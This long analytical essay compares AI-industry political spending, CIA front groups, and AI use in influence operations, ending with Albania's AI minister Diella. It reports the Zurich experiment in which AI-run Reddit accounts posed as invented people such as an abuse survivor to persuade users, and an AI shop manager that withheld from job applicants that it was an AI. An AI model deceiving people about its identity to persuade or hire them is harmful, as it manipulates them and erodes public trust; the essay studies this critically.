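The case that donors bought access is strongest for the Trump administration. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's gifts after Trump's 2024 victory, including to his inaugural committee, gave it influence over policy. Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC in 2025. Like Leading the Future, the administration opposes state regulation of AI. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill.

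Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on political money, but the pattern it describes may also arise because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Trump might have opposed state AI laws without receiving anything. Still, getting a meeting with a politician is easier than changing their position, and someone who gives $25 million can very likely get one.

Access would also explain the spending on safe seats. A candidate who is going to win anyway doesn't need the help, but she'll know who gave it when a bill on AI comes up. But some Democrats found such support embarrassing. In *COALITION LETTER* (2026), The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups publicly urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement.

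Kovacevich thought much of the spending was a signal to politicians. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. Fairshake had shown how this could work in 2024, when it took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator. The threat looks weaker now, because the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning in 2026 and he won anyway.

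The AI industry's threats did not silence its most visible opponents. Fiefia criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the Utah state Senate, won in June, and promised to keep working on AI policy. Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. But some of the money may have kept other legislators from speaking out or introducing bills. Nobody has measured this effect, and a decision not to introduce a bill doesn't make the news.

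There's no sign that the money won public approval. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area. Opinion might have been worse without the advertising. But in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Public First's organizers attributed a surge in donations, including $20 million in ten days, to anger at the pro-AI super PACs, though fundraisers have an incentive to say so.

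The AI industry's money could still help win votes despite the industry's unpopularity, because most people weren't voting about AI. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue. American Mission spent about $372,000 on its ad for Gober, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and he won his primary. A Texan who voted for him because he was a "MAGA warrior" could still have disliked AI as much as before.

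## The CIA's secret funding of student and cultural groups

From 1950 to 1967 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly funded student and cultural groups, though most members thought their group was independent. By contrast, some of the nonprofits that campaigned on AI in 2026 didn't have to name their donors, but anyone could see that they had donors with an interest in AI.

*Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999) gives an unusually detailed account, based on the agency's files and interviews with about three dozen retired officers and agents. Michael Warner was a CIA historian writing for colleagues, so he had little need to defend the agency to the public. But he admired some of the people he wrote about and dedicated the book to the man who ran the cultural group.

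### Why the CIA hid behind other people

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union backed organizations that claimed to speak for the world's students, workers or writers. For example, students from 38 countries founded the International Union of Students in Prague in 1946, but Eastern European Communists and Soviet agents dominated its head office. The CIA wanted rivals to these groups. A socialist in Paris was unlikely to believe a US government leaflet but might listen to another socialist.

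College student governments founded the US National Student Association in 1947, and its leaders valued its independence. In February 1951 a CIA official noted that the main objection to working with the association was that it had never knowingly taken government money.

One of its officers already had. Fred Houghteling, the association's executive secretary, later said that in 1950 a friend and two other men drove him to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin. They told him that the government would pay for the association's delegates to attend a congress in Prague and would disguise the money as a gift from two rich philanthropists. Houghteling and a colleague who knew nothing about the plan then traveled to Chicago and asked the philanthropists for donations. By 1952 the CIA had a lasting arrangement with the association's leaders.

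The agency created the Congress for Cultural Freedom itself. It approved $50,000 for a conference of anti-Communist intellectuals in West Berlin in June 1950. The novelist Arthur Koestler read a "Freedom Manifesto" there to 15,000 people, without knowing who had paid for the event. The Congress then became a permanent organization in Paris under Michael Josselson, a CIA officer. By 1960 it had committees in 19 countries and published six major journals. The best known in English was Encounter, a London monthly that the poet Stephen Spender and the American writer Irving Kristol founded in 1953.

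Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, worried about anyone with a visible link to Washington. Melvin Lasky had done more than anybody to organize the Berlin conference, but he worked for the American occupation authorities in Germany. Wisner refused to support the Congress for Cultural Freedom until Lasky left.

The groups also had to behave as if they were independent. Josselson thought European leftists would trust the Congress only if it sometimes criticized the United States. In 1953 it asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who faced execution for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. The student association opposed racial segregation, partly because its leaders believed in integration and partly because foreign students were watching.

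In 1957 the Congress helped send a group of American writers, including John Steinbeck and Ralph Ellison, to a conference in Tokyo. According to the CIA's history, such people were effective because their support looked spontaneous and sincere. A Japanese journalist thought the event was worth ten years of the US government's official information work. Steinbeck had earned his reputation by writing novels, and the CIA could use it by keeping its own role hidden.

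### The money and the people who knew

A typical payment began in a paper foundation that a law office ran for the CIA. It might then pass through a genuine charity. For example, the Rabb Foundation in Boston received $15,000 from the Independence Foundation and soon gave the same amount to the Farfield Foundation, the official patron of the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Warner cites a Senate investigation of grants over $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966, excluding those from the three largest foundations. It found that CIA money was involved in nearly half of the grants for international activities.

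The student association received about $3.5 million from the CIA up to 1966, according to the agency's history. In The Harvard Crimson's *Ties With CIA Got NSA Deferments, 91% of Funds*, the association's president gave a similar total and said that 91% of the association's budget had at one point come from the agency. The CIA has withheld the total for the Congress. In the 1953 fiscal year, the division that ran these programs had more than $28 million. Much of that went to émigré broadcasting and similar projects, and about $2.3 million was for cultural, labor and voluntary groups.

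CIA officers called people who knew about the money "witting". Witting members of the student association included a small circle of elected officers and former officers, some of whom had gone to work for the agency. In the Congress, apparently only one member of the first executive committee was witting.

Many others had heard rumors and didn't try to confirm them. Walter Laqueur, who edited one of the Congress's journals, remembered not trying very hard to find out. Norman Podhoretz, a candidate to become an editor of Encounter in 1958, thought there was no point in asking, because anyone who knew would have to deny it. At a meeting of the Congress's almost bankrupt American branch, the chairman said he would "phone Allen" for money. Allen Dulles was the director of the CIA, but nobody objected.

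Each additional insider made exposure more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people know a secret and there is a 5% chance each year that one of them exposes it. The chance that it survives for twelve years is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54%. If each person is just as likely to talk, the chance falls to about 29% with twenty people and about 9% with forty.

Nobody knows the CIA's actual risk of exposure, which must have changed from year to year. But the student association was a particularly bad place to keep a secret. It elected new officers every year, so the number of people who knew kept growing, and the CIA could not choose the winners.

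### How the secret came out

The first serious leaks came from tax paperwork. In late 1957 the tax authorities began requiring foundations to list their donors as well as their grants. The donor list was supposed to be confidential, but accountants and clerks often put it in the public file by mistake. Senior officials in the Kennedy administration saw the danger in 1961, but according to the CIA's history, no single office had the authority to fix the system.

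In 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating the tax affairs of foundations, named eight funds that had passed on CIA money. John McCone, the CIA's director, told President Lyndon Johnson that the agency could do little except keep quiet and find new ways to pay.

The New York Times linked the Congress and Encounter to the CIA in April 1966. Kristol, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and other well-known figures publicly defended the Congress's independence. That September the Ford Foundation replaced the CIA as the Congress's funder.

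By then the student association's secret CIA funding was also at risk of exposure. Its president, Philip Sherburne, wanted to end the relationship. Michael Wood, the association's fundraiser, had threatened to resign because he wasn't getting enough responsibility. Over lunch in March 1966, Sherburne told him that he couldn't have full control of fundraising because the CIA was one of the donors.

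Wood lost his job that September and took a 50-page memo to Ramparts, a left-wing magazine. Warner suspects that he wanted revenge on the people who had fired him, whereas Spyscape's podcast episode *The Mighty Wurlitzer* attributes the leak to his conscience. Reporters working on Ramparts' *A Short Account of International Student Politics and the Cold War* (1967) checked his story against foundation records. They traced the money by looking for charities that received a sum from one suspicious foundation and soon gave away the same amount.

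Sherburne's successor, Eugene Groves, heard about the investigation on New Year's Day 1967. He wanted the government to admit its part, hoping this would protect the association's tax exemption and its staff's draft deferments. He also needed time to get an exchange student safely out of Poland. On February 13 a New York Times reporter saw an advertisement for the Ramparts article and read it over the phone to Groves, who confirmed the story.

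The State Department acknowledged the funding the next day, and Johnson ordered the CIA to stop its secret aid to student groups. Within a week, reporters had connected dozens of other organizations to the agency. The CIA had saved itself work by paying many groups through the same foundations, so records that exposed one group led reporters to the rest.

Johnson appointed Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official at the State Department, to lead a three-man review panel that included Richard Helms, then the CIA's director. Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* reports Katzenbach's finding that the agency had followed National Security Council policies set between 1952 and 1954. In March the panel recommended that no federal agency secretly fund the country's educational or private voluntary organizations, and Johnson accepted this. The CIA's history concludes that few if any careers at the agency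 suffered. Helms remained director for about five more years.

### What exposure did to the groups

The student association's membership rose from 330 colleges to 354 in the months after the scandal, and it found other donors, although Kramer's *CIA Will Survive* had called it "discredited" within days. The tax authorities revoked its exemption, and six of its staff lost appeals to avoid the draft, but officials had been preparing both decisions before the scandal.

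That recovery is weak evidence that foreigners still trusted the association, because American colleges belonged to it mainly for its work at home, while the CIA had paid mainly for its work abroad. The International Student Conference, the Western rival to the Communist-dominated union in Prague, fell apart in 1969, and the union outlived it by decades.

Josselson resigned from the Congress in 1967. The Congress changed its name and carried on with money from the Ford Foundation, but it never regained its influence and closed in 1979. Hiwar, a Beirut magazine that the Congress had funded, published its last issue in the spring of 1967. Suspicion of the United States was already strong in the Arab world, so a link to the CIA did more damage to a magazine there than to one in London.

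In May 1967 Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible for these programs, wrote that one of Encounter's editors had been a CIA agent. Spender and his fellow editor Frank Kermode resigned. Lasky, who had joined the magazine in 1958, stayed. He admitted that he had known about the CIA's funding before it became public, but nobody has shown that he was an agent. Encounter was published until 1990.

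Warner writes that the Congress's prominent supporters kept their reputations. That seems right about Galbraith, whose readers had plenty of other reasons to take him seriously. Less famous people found it harder to separate themselves from the scandal. Robert Beyers, who had handled the student association's publicity in the 1950s, said, "The few who knew prostituted us all." Twelve of the association's former presidents, who had all known about the CIA funding, signed a letter defending what they had done.

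### Saunders and Wilford on who was in control

In *Who Paid the Piper?*, her 1999 book on the Congress, the British historian Frances Stonor Saunders argues that the money came with conditions and that American cultural propaganda resembled the Soviet kind. One of her examples is an essay by Dwight Macdonald that harshly criticized American life. *Encounter* accepted it in 1958, then dropped it after the Congress's Paris office objected.

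Hugh Wilford, a historian at California State University, Long Beach, puts more weight on what the recipients wanted. Wisner reportedly compared his network of front groups to a Wurlitzer, a theater organ on which he could play any tune. In *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008), Wilford argues that people in these groups often ignored the CIA's direction and used the agency for their own purposes.

Warner's evidence supports parts of both accounts. In 1967 Helms told a House committee that the agency had made "no effort whatever" to guide the student association's use of the money. But Warner found that CIA officers and their contacts had substantial influence over all three groups he studied. In 1950 most of the association's leaders didn't want to split the world's students into rival blocs, but with the CIA's help they were soon leading one.

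According to the CIA's history, the agency rarely interfered in the political debates of the National Student Association (NSA). NSA members passed resolutions criticizing the Vietnam War in 1965 and 1966, while the CIA was still funding the group. One former officer recalled, "Actually we thought NSA was running CIA".

The Congress's American branch was free enough to defy the CIA, but it may have lost its funding for doing so. CIA officers wanted the branch to keep quiet about Joseph McCarthy, the senator who accused many Americans of Communist sympathies, because they feared he might turn on the agency. The branch helped publish a book attacking him anyway. The CIA cut off the branch's money, and the branch suspended its activities in January 1957.

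A sponsor can often get what it wants without giving orders, by choosing people who already agree with it. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* argues similarly about the Congress that the CIA promoted and manipulated views that already existed on the left. Suppose ten magazines are struggling to survive, and a sponsor secretly rescues the two it likes best. Their editors can keep printing exactly what they believe, but a few years later readers may have only those two to choose from. Wilford would then be right about the editors' sincerity, and Saunders about the sponsor's influence on the debate.

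People like Koestler and Steinbeck had earned their readers' trust before the CIA paid for anything. The agency's money mostly helped them reach more people, by paying for plane tickets, offices and printing. But readers also trusted the Congress for Cultural Freedom because they wrongly thought no government was behind it. A reader who learned the truth in 1967 could still believe that Spender had meant what he wrote, but could no longer tell which essays had gone unpublished or whether Encounter would have existed without the CIA.

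Laqueur thought the Congress for Cultural Freedom had more freedom under the CIA than it would have had under the big foundations. He may be right, since Josselson protected it from interference and the agency had a reason to let it seem unruly. But readers could not judge the arrangement for themselves.

The American tobacco companies borrowed scientists' reputations without hiding that they were paying. In January 1954 they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund research into smoking and health, guided by independent scientists. The organization they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants to universities for decades. Much of the research was sound, but a good deal of it had little to do with whether cigarettes killed people. Industry lawyers picked some of the projects, so the council was less independent than the companies claimed. The companies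 meanwhile used its existence to suggest that the question of whether cigarettes killed people was still open. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had defrauded the public.

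## AI accounts posing as people on Reddit, and other hidden uses of human fronts

The CIA needed real students and writers to run its student and cultural groups, and eventually one of the insiders talked. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team at the University of Zurich used AI instead of real people to write comments for 34 accounts whose supposed owners did not exist. The comments appeared on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users.

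### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

People post on r/ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged. Someone might post that teachers in shortage subjects should earn more, and other users reply with objections. Posters award a mark called a delta to replies that make them reconsider.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes three kinds of AI-written reply, which the team assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the AI saw only the post. For personalized replies, it also received another AI's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it went up.

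Some of the comments used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. It counts more than 1,700 comments in all. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments that became public, covers 1,532.

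The draft measured success by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The human figure covers only direct replies to a post and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion that followed. The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "comment karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

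Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. The researchers told the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members on April 26. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces their announcement, which also accused the team of switching from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting the commission again.

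The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it said that "suppressing publication is not proportionate", because it thought the risks were minimal and the findings important. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Retraction Watch later learned that the ethics committee had made recommendations the researchers did not follow.

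Reddit reacted more strongly than the university. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers then apologized, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

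### What the withdrawn draft can support

The draft is a short summary that never went through peer review, and its main comparison, three to six times the human success rate, is less reliable than it looks. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because it excluded all posts that their authors later deleted. People who delete a post may be less likely to have enjoyed the discussion.

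If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned deltas. On the pessimistic assumption that no comment on a deleted post persuaded anyone, the success rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate but less than half the 15% that the draft's figures imply.

The human average also includes hurried, low-effort replies. The draft partly addresses this by comparing the AI with experienced users who had each earned at least 30 deltas. The AI's generic replies did better than about 96% of these users, and its personalized replies did better than 98%. But the AI accounts skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, and human users may have answered more of those.

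A bigger problem is that the draft does not compare comments that used an invented identity with comments that didn't, so nobody can tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the lies. Posters may have awarded some deltas for a moving but false story. Giving a delta is also a small public courtesy, and nobody asked the posters a month later whether they still held their new views.

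According to the draft, no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit's own systems did better, since the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The order of events is unclear, though, and Reddit says it learned of the experiment only afterward.

The draft is therefore decent evidence that AI accounts with false identities could pass as people for months on a forum full of people practiced at arguing, and win some of the arguments. It can't establish how much better they were at it than people, or why.

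### Whether the accounts had to hide

The researchers said that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In one sense that is true, since the moderators said they would have refused permission. But other researchers have studied hidden persuasion with people who had agreed to take part in an experiment. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, which involved no unsuspecting users, although no one could award a delta on a copy.

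It is also unclear whether the arguments would have been less persuasive with a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing.

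Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. So the label probably reduced the effect by less than a fifth, if at all. But older people moved about three points less when they thought the writer was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert.

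Few people have firm opinions on these issues, and the label described the AI as an expert. Other experiments have found that people respond worse to messages labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments attributed to humans. In another, people disliked AI-written vaccine messages when the label named an AI instead of a health authority.

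Those experiments asked people what they thought of a message, while Gallegos and colleagues measured how much it persuaded them. The two can differ, as in another experiment the survey describes, where readers who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

A reader can judge an argument about teachers' pay without knowing who wrote it, but her main reason to believe a claim about what happens in a domestic violence shelter is that the writer works there. Labeling the writer as an AI would remove that reason, though it might leave the argument about pay as persuasive as before. The Zurich accounts therefore had to hide that they were AI when they drew on their invented lives, but they might not have needed to when they only made arguments.

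### Changing someone's mind and earning their trust

Much larger experiments have measured how persuasive AI can be when people know they are talking to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's views by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

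Personalizing the argument added less than half a point on average, which fits the small gap between personalized and generic replies on Reddit. Supplying more facts and evidence had a larger effect. But the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most users rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks such as planning trips. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot and then had a single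 conversation with one that openly tried to change their mind.

The table puts the results on a common 100-point scale, which for Velez and colleagues means converting a five-point one.

| What people encountered | Average change in opinion | Study |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-word message | About 7 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| One policy message | 9.7 points (before and after, with no control group) | Gallegos and colleagues |
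| One conversation with the most persuasive model | 11.8 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| One openly persuasive conversation | About 12 points | Velez and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | About 1 point | Velez and colleagues |

The hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even the people who did encounter it, as a passing remark in a chat about household budgets, moved only about a fifth as much as people who had several minutes of open argument.

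The researchers told their chatbot to be subtle and did not train it specially to persuade, so a company that pushed harder might get a larger effect. The company would also be easier to catch, since even the subtle version made users more likely to feel it was biased and trying to persuade them. It also made them less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend.

Persuading people is not the same as becoming a source they trust. Someone who changes her mind about teachers' pay after one good reply has no particular reason to believe the next thing its writer posts. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, during four weeks of ordinary use before any hidden persuasion began. The increase seems to have come from the chatbot's usefulness. People who trusted the chatbot were somewhat easier to persuade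 than people who didn't, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The Zurich accounts earned 10,000 points of karma, a kind of reputation that they lost when Reddit banned them. Readers of Encounter who learned that the CIA had funded it could still believe that Stephen Spender had meant what he wrote there, whereas readers of r/ChangeMyView learned that an AI had written the accounts' comments and that no person had meant them.

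The AI accounts also gave the forum's human members reason to doubt one another. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch commented that they "would become unpersuadable" if such accounts became common. An honest survivor of abuse would then find it harder to be believed, just as honest sellers suffer when shoppers suspect every five-star review.

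### A research center and seven journalists

Governments that run covert campaigns still use real people. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators used ChatGPT.

The Russian campaign set up a Social Research Center that claimed to study Indian communities in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators seem to have controlled the center through a made-up person and hired local researchers. These researchers apparently didn't know whom they were working for, which the CIA would call being "unwitting". Much of what the center published was their original research.

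The campaign's main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators produced fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

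The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and posed as them to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed the comments.

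Greif and Rubin's point about legitimating agents may help explain the difference. An editor can reject an article, so readers give some weight to her decision to accept it, while a comment goes through no such selection. The operators could easily write both with AI, but only the articles came with someone else's reputation attached. However, follower counts don't measure how many people read the articles, and OpenAI's findings don't establish that the articles changed anyone's opinion.

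These campaigns came to light partly because the operators used ChatGPT for office work. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians used it to write updates for their bosses, which revealed campaigns that nobody had traced to Russia. Outsiders can't inspect the chats, and OpenAI benefits from looking vigilant, but it concluded only that the operations closely resembled those of the years before AI, with some of the work made easier.

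### When the employer is an AI

In those campaigns, people gave the orders and AI helped. A few experiments have reversed this by letting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hire people.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests such agents, gave one called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is a very small case of a concealed principal, and the motive is much the same as the CIA's. Fortune (2026) reports that another agent, at an experimental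 café, advertised for a barista, read the résumés, held the interviews and made the offers.

In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and acted only after the lab told it to look up its own rules. People at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay, so a shop assistant who follows Luna's schedule may be accepting the company's authority rather than Luna's. Similarly, merchants who paid duties to the foreign-run Chinese customs service may have been accepting China's authority. The shop is therefore weak evidence about whether people would take orders from an AI with no company behind it.

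People might well act as fronts for AI if they were paid. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands and photographs, opened on February 1, 2026, and by the next morning 130 people had offered their services, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Work was harder to find, and the reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

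### Whether AI makes a secret easier to keep

A covert campaign that uses AI to write its articles and comments needs fewer writers, so fewer people could fall out with their boss and leak a memo to a magazine. In the earlier CIA example, a secret was much more likely to last with ten insiders than with forty. The Zurich team ran 34 fake personas without hiring anyone to play them.

But AI also creates new ways to get caught. If the company that supplies the AI has a 10% chance each year of noticing the campaign, the chance that a secret with ten insiders lasts twelve years falls from 54% to about 15%. A sponsor that runs a model on its own computers avoids that risk, though its accounts still have to avoid detection by the platforms where they post. An agent that truthfully answers anyone who asks whether it is an AI is also poorly suited to keeping the campaign secret.

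Employees who don't know about a deception can't reveal it, but they can get suspicious. The Latin American researchers had colleagues and were paid, but their boss didn't exist, and any of them might eventually have asked to meet him. AI that can hold a convincing phone conversation could delay that request, and it might let a sponsor employ many more people without telling any of them the truth. So far the public evidence comes from campaigns that were exposed, so it is a poor guide to how many have stayed hidden.

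Identity checks would help most against crowds of invented people. If every account on a forum had to belong to a verified person, the Zurich team would have needed 34 real people to let it use their names, and any of them could have revealed the experiment. The same requirement would drive away some of the kinds of people the accounts pretended to be, such as survivors of abuse who post only because nobody knows who they are. A website could reduce this problem by having an outside service confirm that each user is a real person without passing on the user's name.

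Such checks would have done nothing about the Social Research Center's staff, who were real people with real names. They also can't show whether a verified person wrote her own comments. The public needed to know who was behind the work, as it did with the influencers whom AI companies' allies paid in 2026.

Disclosure laws mostly address a different question, whether a machine wrote the text. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress introduced two bills with a similar aim in 2023. If Gallegos and colleagues are right, labels will barely make an AI's arguments less persuasive. They would still let people decide whether they want to argue with a machine, and would prevent an honest company from giving its chatbot a false life story.

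A government running a covert campaign will ignore such a law. The Russian operators had already disguised their location to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Russia. The law has more force against domestic companies, because regulators can fine them. Regulators could also have independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions, as Velez and colleagues suggest, since a company that secretly steers its users has to do it through the chatbot's answers.

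## Albania's AI minister and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

The Zurich team's AI accounts lost their standing on Reddit once people learned what they were. Albania's government, by contrast, advertised in September 2025 that one of its ministers, Diella, was an AI. A month earlier, ChatGPT users had protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many of them were fond of. Neither Diella nor GPT-4o had paid or threatened anyone.

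A driver who relies on a navigation app follows its directions because they are usually good, but ignores them if she can see that the road is closed. Someone else may feel affection for a chatbot and never take its advice. Legitimacy goes further than reliance or affection, because a builder who thinks an official has the right to award a contract may accept losing it even if he believes he deserved to win.

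### What Diella did

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it was meant to assess every bid for a government contract independently, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Albania hoped to join the European Union by 2030, and several of its former ministers were in prison or on trial.

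Diella's best-known act as a minister was a speech in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time, and that the speech included a complaint that people had hurt Diella by calling it unconstitutional. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

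There is little evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then, Rama was saying Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids, a smaller job than the one he had announced.

### Whose authority it carried

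The president's decree of September 12, 2025, appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for setting up and running Diella. The Albanian government's list of ministers mentions Diella only in Rama's entry.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down this provision and a similar one in a second decree. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or any law. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that they also objected that a machine can't take responsibility for its choices.

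On October 8, 2026, the Court rejected the request by a majority. In its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the Court explained why none of three possible grounds for hearing the case applied. It can review general rules, but these provisions affected only Rama. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the 39 members were not a party to one. It can also decide whether someone is eligible for an office, but it found no officeholder whose eligibility it could examine.

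The Court's full reasoning came out on November 9. The Court described Diella as a computer program with no legal capacity, used to process data in public procurement, and concluded that Diella was neither a minister nor a ministry in the legal sense. The rules on who may hold office therefore didn't apply. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented because they thought the provisions were unconstitutional.

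The opposition lost the case and the decrees remain in force, but the Court accepted much of its argument, holding that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. If Diella recommends a bidder, the legal power to award the contract still belongs to the human official who had it before. Rama had also become more modest in his claims. At the United Nations that September, he called Diella an AI "instrument", according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

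So Diella's authority came from Rama, and Rama's came from a parliamentary majority that his party had just won for the fourth time in a row. The arrangement resembles the one at the San Francisco shop, where an AI manager drew up the schedules but a company was the legal employer. An Albanian official who cooperates with Diella may only be obeying the prime minister.

In return, Rama wanted a reputation for impartiality from Diella. He promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism, according to Tirana Times. Bribing a program is pointless, but the people who decide how it scores bidders on criteria such as price and experience might take a bribe.

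| Bidder | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 77.5 |

Bidder A wins under the first weighting and bidder B under the second. The program applies the weights correctly both times, but a corrupt official who knows roughly what each company will offer can still choose the winner by choosing the weights. Diella's impartiality would matter only if outsiders could see who set the criteria and when.

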